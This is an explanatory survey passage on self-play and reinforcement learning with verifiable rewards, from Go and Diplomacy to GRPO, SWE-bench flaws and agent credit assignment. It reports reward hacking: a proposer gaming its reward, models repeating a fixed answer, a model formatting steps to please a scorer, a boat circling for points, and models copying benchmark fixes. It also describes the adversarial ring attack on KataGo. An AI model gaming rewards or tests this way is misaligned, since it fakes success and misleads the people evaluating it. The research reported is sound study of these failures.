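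StarCraft is therefore weaker evidence than chess or Go that self-play alone is enough. Every game gave an exact result, but human records helped AlphaStar find sensible strategies, and DeepMind had to design a varied set of opponents to keep it from forgetting them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents in this way may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though it requires more computation.

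### Conventions in Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nobody can win without cooperation, so players have to predict whom the others will trust and when they will break an agreement. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained agents on a version without messages, using no data from human games. The method was very strong in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, however, the agents settled on a way of playing that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. They had learned to play well with one another, but other groups of players had different expectations.

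Cicero, which the same company, by then called Meta, published in 2022, plays the full game with messages. It combines a language model with a separate planning algorithm, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, describe it. Its planner looks for profitable moves but pays a penalty for departing from what people would probably do. In a simplified form, the probability that it chooses an action a is proportional to

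h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action, which a model estimates from human games, and Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. A larger λ keeps the program closer to human play. Suppose people support an ally in 70% of similar positions and attack in 30%, and the expected payoff is 0.6 for attacking and 0.5 for supporting. The program then attacks 32% of the time when λ is 1, 54% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01.

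In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It learned how people behave by training on human games, which it could not have done from the rules.

The cause is easier to see in Hanabi, a purely cooperative game, than in Diplomacy, which mixes conflict with cooperation. In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in order and may give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. All players receive the same score.

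Good players give each hint extra meaning. One pair of copies might learn in self-play that a hint about red means "play your newest card", while another pair learns that it means "throw your newest card away". Each pair can do very well together, but a player from one pair will ruin the game when partnered with a player from the other. In experiments, agents have scored close to the maximum with their own copies and very poorly with agents from other training runs.

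In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reduced the problem with a method called other-play. During training they shuffled the names of the colours differently for each partner, so the partners couldn't rely on a convention that treats red differently from blue, a distinction the rules don't make. The agents played better with unfamiliar partners, including people. The method works for conventions that break a symmetry in the rules, but human habits in business or politics rarely fit that pattern.

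In both games the score was exact and the computer could replay the game as often as needed. But the score measured how well an agent played with copies of itself, and the researchers wanted to know how well it would play with people. This is the same kind of error as in the clinic's satisfaction survey, and more self-play would not correct it.

### How amateurs' mistakes beat a superhuman program

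Go has two players with no shared interests, so it seems to avoid both problems. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The training method differed from self-play in two main ways. The adversary always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

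The first adversary won by getting KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

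The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and obtained an adversary that was much harder to stop. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

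The adversary beats KataGo, but it plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. These results form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among highly skilled players.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the attack against several other Go programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

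KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the defended program, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later KataGo networks, which had trained on more positions of this kind. They also ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary learned to beat the defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the blind spot. The transformer also lost to ring attacks. The table gives results for the original attack and the other two defences.

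| Defence | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97.3% | 4,096 | 14% |
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | New attack that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
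| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries, and new ones had more difficulty beating it when it searched more. Wang and colleagues think that much more such training could make attacks on KataGo require too much computation to be practical. But the defended programs seemed to learn to counter particular versions of the attack without learning the general rule about rings, which Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach to a novice.

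With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that always faces an opponent with the same strength and habits may have little reason to explore unusual positions. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, neither learns that the ring is in danger. Training then never tests the program's mistaken assessment that the ring is safe, even though the result of every game is correct.

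Despite this weakness, KataGo still beats the best human players in ordinary games, so fast and exact feedback produced the average skill that Wei's law would predict. The attacks show that a program with this skill can still make errors that a beginner would avoid. An occasional blunder is acceptable in a training partner for Go players, but if a program controls access to a bank account, attackers will look for one.

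### Self-play for language models

Language models usually get verifiable rewards by answering problems that people have collected. Self-play might remove that dependence, but a model that writes its own problems needs a way to check the answers. In Go, the rules provide that check. Recent self-play methods for language models differ mainly in what they use instead.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python, the programming language. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. It then receives tasks of three kinds as solver:

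- given the program and the input, predict the output
- given the program and the output, find an input that produces it
- given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program

The system runs the code to determine whether each answer is correct. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs when run twice.

The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share m of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

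proposer's reward = 0 if m is 0 or 1, and 1 − m otherwise

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer receives 0.75. The proposer receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves, since the solver would learn nothing from it. This gives language models something like the well-matched opponent that AlphaZero gets by playing itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although it is highest for tasks that the solver solves only once.

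One run started from a model with 7 billion parameters that already specialised in code. Its average score on standard tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, about 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, though the tasks it generated for itself were all about code.

Training on human data still gave better results in some comparisons. Several models trained on collected mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, up to 45.8 compared with 39.1 for self-play. When Zhao and colleagues started from a different model, Llama 3.1, self-play added 3.2 points to the overall average, while collected problems added 4.5. "Zero data" is also a narrower claim than AlphaZero's, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

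Larger models gained more. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks similar to those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving.

SPIRAL kept actual games, with a language model playing both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Liu, Yu and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before each move and gave it a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of the game. Going first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average reward for that game and side from each reward. If the first player averages 0.4, for example, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.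 Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell from about 44% to 40%.

Self-play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Self-play also did better than practice against a fixed opponent. A model that trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that beat Gemini. In self-play the win rate stayed near 50%, because the opponent improved too.

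The gain depended heavily on the starting model. It was 10.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base but only 1.4 for a model that had already trained on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game with three cards can hardly teach much mathematics, so self-play probably made the model better at using abilities it already had. The training was also very short, at 400 steps compared with AlphaZero's 700,000. Liu and colleagues chose this length by analysing when progress converged.

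Later systems went beyond code and simple games. In R-Zero, a "challenger" poses problems near the limit of what a "solver" can do, and both start from the same model. Agent0 extends the idea to tasks that require tools, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The survey also describes a study which found that self-play tends to collapse unless the system controls which problems enter its training and the rewards are tied to something outside the model.

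The first condition can fail when the proposer, which writes the problems, finds an easy way to earn its reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this. Under a reward like Absolute Zero's, for instance, a proposer could ask for a single digit from the middle of a calculation too long for the solver to follow. The solver would guess correctly about one time in ten, so the proposer would earn about 0.9 even though the solver had nothing to learn from the task.

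The second condition is hard to meet outside mathematics and code. R-Zero has no Python interpreter to check its answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works as long as the solver is usually right. But *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes research showing that models trained for a long time on agreement alone can learn to ignore the question and repeat a fixed answer. A model that answers "7" to every question always agrees with itself, so it receives the full reward.

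## Automatic checks in coding and mathematics

A language model needs better feedback than its own judgment of its answers, and problems with an independent check can provide it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on exercises with known answers, programming tasks with tests, and theorems whose proofs software can check. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the check is usually right.

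### One round of training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed a widely used algorithm for RLVR called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. The training program records how probable the model considered each word, or piece of a word, as it wrote.
2. A verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
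3. The program compares each score with the others in the group. An answer with score r has an "advantage" of A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words in answers with positive advantages more probable, and the words in answers with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If seven were correct, each would have an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong answer would have −2.65. Each answer with the rarer result in a group therefore has a larger effect.

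Training assigns the same advantage to every word in an answer, so it reinforces the useless steps in a correct solution along with the useful ones. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, gave the network a separate target for each move.

To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the size of each update. For each word, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

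Here ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for drifting. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives about 0.2 as a typical value for ε. At that value, a word in a correct answer that started with a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit for rising above 0.12.

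If all eight answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every score equals it, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with equal scores contributes almost nothing to the update. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is all correct or all wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5% or 95%, and 92% when p is 1% or 99%. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model solves some of the time.

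When Verma trained a model on a task beyond its ability, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. However, a group of attempts that all receive the same score does not always mean that training is failing. He nearly stopped training a larger model on competition mathematics because 70% of steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

Go does not have this problem, because every game has a winner. Even two copies of AlphaZero playing at random produced wins and losses to learn from. Random text, however, almost never contains a correct proof, so RLVR relies on pretraining to produce the first successes.

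Developers can also give partial credit or add easier problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a path-finding puzzle that the original model always failed. After the researchers mixed in versions with fewer branches and shorter paths, the model learned to solve every version, including the hard one. They suggest that the easy puzzles taught it steps such as following a branch to its end and backtracking, so that it could then reach a full solution by chance.

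### Three kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares a final answer with a known one. It can check a number in a fraction of a second, but it does not check the reasoning behind it. Unit tests, like those for the median function, check a program's results on chosen inputs, while Lean checks every step of a proof.

| Verifier | What people must supply | How a wrong answer can pass | How a correct answer can fail |
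|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A problem with a known answer | A guess or faulty reasoning gives the right number | The answer is in an unexpected format |
| Unit tests | Tests of the intended behaviour | The tests miss a case, or the program handles only the tested inputs | The tests demand details that the task did not mention |
| Lean | A formal statement of the theorem | The formal statement differs from the intended one | The idea is sound, but the model cannot write out every step |

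Lean is the most exact of the three, although it can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistakenly formalizes a theorem with contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. But people can check a statement of a few lines much more easily than a proof of a million lines.

### From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to late 2026

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an early demonstration of how much RLVR could do. They applied it directly to a pretrained model, without supervised finetuning. The model received one reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning in the required place. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

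The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also wrote longer answers and began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either habit. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added other kinds of training to produce the more polished R1.

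The same project provides some evidence that slow checks hold learning back. Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate. R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built from the same pretrained model. The comparison is suggestive because the team and the starting model were the same, but software tasks are also longer than competition problems and may be harder for other reasons.

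AI has since moved from school competitions to research mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no answer key to match, so Lean checked it. Specialists have to read a claimed proof in ordinary mathematical prose before anyone can rely on it, and this may take months. Any count of the open problems that AI has solved since September should separate formally checked proofs from claims still under review.

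Programming scores have also risen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best result on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But everyday software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, and the tests used to produce such scores contain many errors.

### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench takes problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the change fixes the problem, while others check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of AI programming ability.

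OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. One task asked for a program to recognise a kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

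The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI reviewed only problems that were difficult for o3, so the true share of flawed problems may be higher.

Models solved some of the flawed problems, apparently because they had seen them before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

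OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. An automated review of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, with a researcher making the final judgments, found 27.4% of them broken. Software engineers who examined the suspicious tasks put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI estimates about 30%. The engineers considered the main flaw to be weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

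If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Overly strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and copying raise them, so the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% does not measure how much the models improved at programming.

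Developers who build training tasks from the same kind of project history risk the same errors in their rewards. Unlike random errors, these do not average out, because a test that requires a name missing from the task description fails the same correct programs every time, and a weak test always rewards the same shortcut.

### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Even accurate tests leave out much of what programmers want from code. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real tasks from open-source projects. Some of its solutions passed all the developers' own tests, but none was ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting.

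METR followed this in 2026 with a larger comparison based on SWE-bench Verified. It asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written changes that the benchmark had marked as correct. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Because maintainers disagree with one another and reject some good work, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and adjusted its estimate for how many of these they rejected.

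The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt, while a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and revise. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, the rejections show that programming includes both work with fast feedback and work with slow feedback. A computer can check within seconds whether a change fixes a bug, but a maintainer may need an hour to judge whether it fits the project, and the problems caused by a confusing design may take a year to appear. RLVR with unit tests trains a model only on the feedback that arrives within seconds. Another model can judge the rest, though less exactly.

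### Training with random rewards

RLVR can improve some models even without correct feedback. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that specialised in mathematics. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by most of the amount that correct rewards produced. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. Neither method did much, if anything, for models from other families.

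Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but they can still change the model because of how GRPO limits updates. With ε at 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the limit applies. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so it never restricts an increase. Training can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues observed that the Qwen model often reasoned by writing computer code, that its answers were more often correct when it did, and that random rewards made this more common.

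Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. They generated new arithmetic problems that it could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced reliable gains. This fits Rad and colleagues' experiment with Python problems, in which accuracy fell once the checker favoured wrong answers. Correct feedback therefore matters, but a higher score after RLVR does not by itself show that the model learned from the verifier. A comparison with random rewards can help to separate gains due to the verifier's feedback from gains with other causes.

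### Whether RLVR creates new ability

The random-reward results raise the possibility that RLVR mainly brings out what the model already learned in pretraining. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

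A hypothetical test with two problems shows how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model more reliable but reduce the range of problems it can solve. Before RLVR, the model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

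In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained by RLVR did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before RLVR than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones. Training on answers from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

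With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school-level problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved in under 5% of attempts. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six problems the researchers could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

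Critics reply that the total number of problems solved can fall even as a model learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed others that the original had solved. The researchers blame the losses on overtraining. Part of the apparent gain could be luck, since a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. But when the researchers updated the model only on the hardest problems, it solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the original did, which is stronger evidence of a real gain.

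*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the original model rarely solved. A small group of attempts at such a problem seldom includes a success, so training does little to preserve the solution while it changes the model in other ways. The paper proposes identifying these problems in advance and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

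The model's training before reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results with both one attempt and 32. The researchers suggest that RLVR merely sharpens a model when earlier finetuning has already shown it solutions to the same questions. This cannot fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments also started from pretrained models without finetuning. Those experiments allowed far more than 32 attempts, and the original models often overtook the trained ones only at those higher numbers.

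*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model more reliable can amount to giving it a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, and even 256 attempts would give it less than a 1% chance of success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it solves the problem in 37% of attempts. The model can now solve a problem it practically never could before, using only steps it could already do.

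Experiments on combining skills support this view. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning. One taught it to recall facts and to use facts given in the question, as separate skills. The other trained it on examples that combined the two skills. On the longest chains of unfamiliar questions, the model that had learned the skills separately scored about 30% after reinforcement learning, while the other scored 15%.

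*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested how far a model can combine skills it has learned. The model learned to write programs that simulate moving and colliding objects. Its success rate stayed near zero until around training step 200, then jumped to about 70%. It could then solve 60–70% of problems that combined the kinds of motion it had practised in new ways. It still almost always failed when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as finding a perfectly repeating path.

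Two papers from November 2026 show that the dispute continues. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its ability to represent mistakes internally, as measured by simple classifiers, hardly changed. They conclude that the model already had the necessary knowledge. But before training began, it could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room for a new ability to show. That figure rose to 96.9% with training, whereas it fell in the results of Yue and colleagues.

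*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting findings. It reports that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model improves most on problems that were already easy for it. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems it solves, but it then forgets how to solve some easy ones. This forgetting hides the gain on familiar kinds of problem, but the model forgets less on unfamiliar kinds, so the total number it solves there can rise.

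On this evidence, RLVR can extend a model's abilities when it already has the components of a solution and sometimes puts them together. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a supporting theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. A forecaster applying Wei's law would therefore need to know how often current models succeed at a task, as well as how easily a computer can check it. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned from problems they had never solved, once the reward gave credit for parts of a solution.

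## Long tasks and settings that cannot be copied

A task can be slow to learn even when its result can be checked exactly. Suppose an agent, a model that acts through software over many steps, spends three hours reconciling a company's accounts and then receives a single score of 1 or 0. The score is correct, but it contains very little information and doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. To learn from such scores, the model also has to attempt the task many times from the same starting point. A developer can't set up these identical attempts when the task involves a live website or a client, because neither can be copied the way a code base can.

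### How much a single score can teach

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what a learner gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail score gives it on average

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result gives the most information, an average of 1 bit, when the chance of success is 50%. The average falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%, because the learner learns almost nothing from a failure it could have predicted.

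In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. He estimates that for most of pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token, a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. Models of o1's generation wrote more than 10,000 tokens before learning whether an answer was right, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would then provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing. These figures assume that the model succeeds about half the time. At a 1% success rate, it would get a twelfth as much information from each attempt.

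Long attempts also delay feedback. If each attempt lasts eight hours, a thousand updates in a row take eleven months, even if the verifier is instantaneous.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, builds on the second point. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Imitating the model's own successful attempts works less well, even though it provides a signal on every token. The post's explanation is that most of the signal in imitation concerns incidental wording, while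 reinforcement learning's single score concerns only success. But a few bits can make only a small change to the model, so it must already be close to succeeding.

This agrees with the evidence that RLVR works best on problems a model sometimes solves. It also implies that Ord's factor of a million does not make learning a given skill a million times slower. Ord expects the main effect to be a loss of breadth. Pretraining on internet text improved models at thousands of things that nobody had targeted, whereas DeepMind found that reinforcement learning on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another.

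In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tries to measure the inefficiency directly. He estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to produce the same gain as letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

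### Which step deserves the credit

GRPO gives every word equal credit, which works tolerably for short answers, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains why it works poorly for agents. A solution to a competition problem may run to 30,000 tokens in a single response. An agent's episode often has between 10 and 100 turns, each consisting of an action and the software's response, and can exceed 100,000 tokens. If the agent gives a wrong command on turn 3 and the task fails, training discourages dozens of sensible later actions as strongly as the mistake. Zhang estimates that in a 100-turn episode, the signal about any one action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than it is for a single answer.

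If one choice among many raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, an experimenter would need about 39,000 attempts with each option to detect the difference reliably, according to the clinic's sample-size formula. Training doesn't require that much certainty about each choice, since small errors in different directions partly cancel, but it still needs many attempts.

One remedy is to return to a point partway through an attempt and let the model finish from there several times. If it succeeds in six of ten continuations from just before a step but only two of ten from just after it, the step was probably a mistake. Zhang reports that VinePPO, a method of this kind, improved on a standard algorithm on two sets of mathematics problems. But running ten continuations from each of 100 points in a single attempt requires 1,000 extra partial attempts.

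In mathematics, a developer can return to an earlier point in a task by giving the model its own unfinished text again. An agent's developer must also restore the files, accounts and web pages to their earlier state. Zhang proves that a written log cannot always substitute for restoring that state. Suppose a sales agent offers a discount only to hesitant customers, the log doesn't record who was hesitant, and every customer buys. The hesitant customers may have left without the discount, or they may have bought anyway while the confident ones would have taken a discount as a sign of poor quality and left. Offering everyone the discount would work better than offering it to no one in the first case and worse in the second, but the log is identical in both.

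### Rewards for steps and for partial success

Another remedy is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step as it happens. This gives the learner more feedback, but the scores are guesses. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods that had to deal with the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a small language model on mathematics, replacing the verifier's reward with the product of the step scores. The model then solved 31.2% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 71.1% after ordinary training with the verifier. It had learned to write steps that scored well, for example by numbering them neatly, whether or not they led to the right answer. On hard problems, its answers averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a second, independent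 scorer.

The paper's own method relies on the verifier whenever some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, which happened at first on 45.6% of the training problems. Each step is then given its own score plus all later scores in the attempt, so it gets credit for the steps it leads to. Averaged over six tests, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a larger one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, in which a rise from 7.35% to 9.93% on one test counts as 35%.

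Developers can also score partial success without a learned scorer. An agent might receive a quarter of the reward for finding the right flight and the rest for booking it. Ord accepts that graded scores can carry more than one bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Graded scores can also reward the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

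Recent methods for agents try to combine both kinds of credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a score for the whole episode with comparisons between individual steps. It sets the mixture at each step using the probability the model assigned to its own response, which requires no extra attempts. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. Both settings are much simpler than an office, and the models were small.

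### Why computer use lagged behind programming

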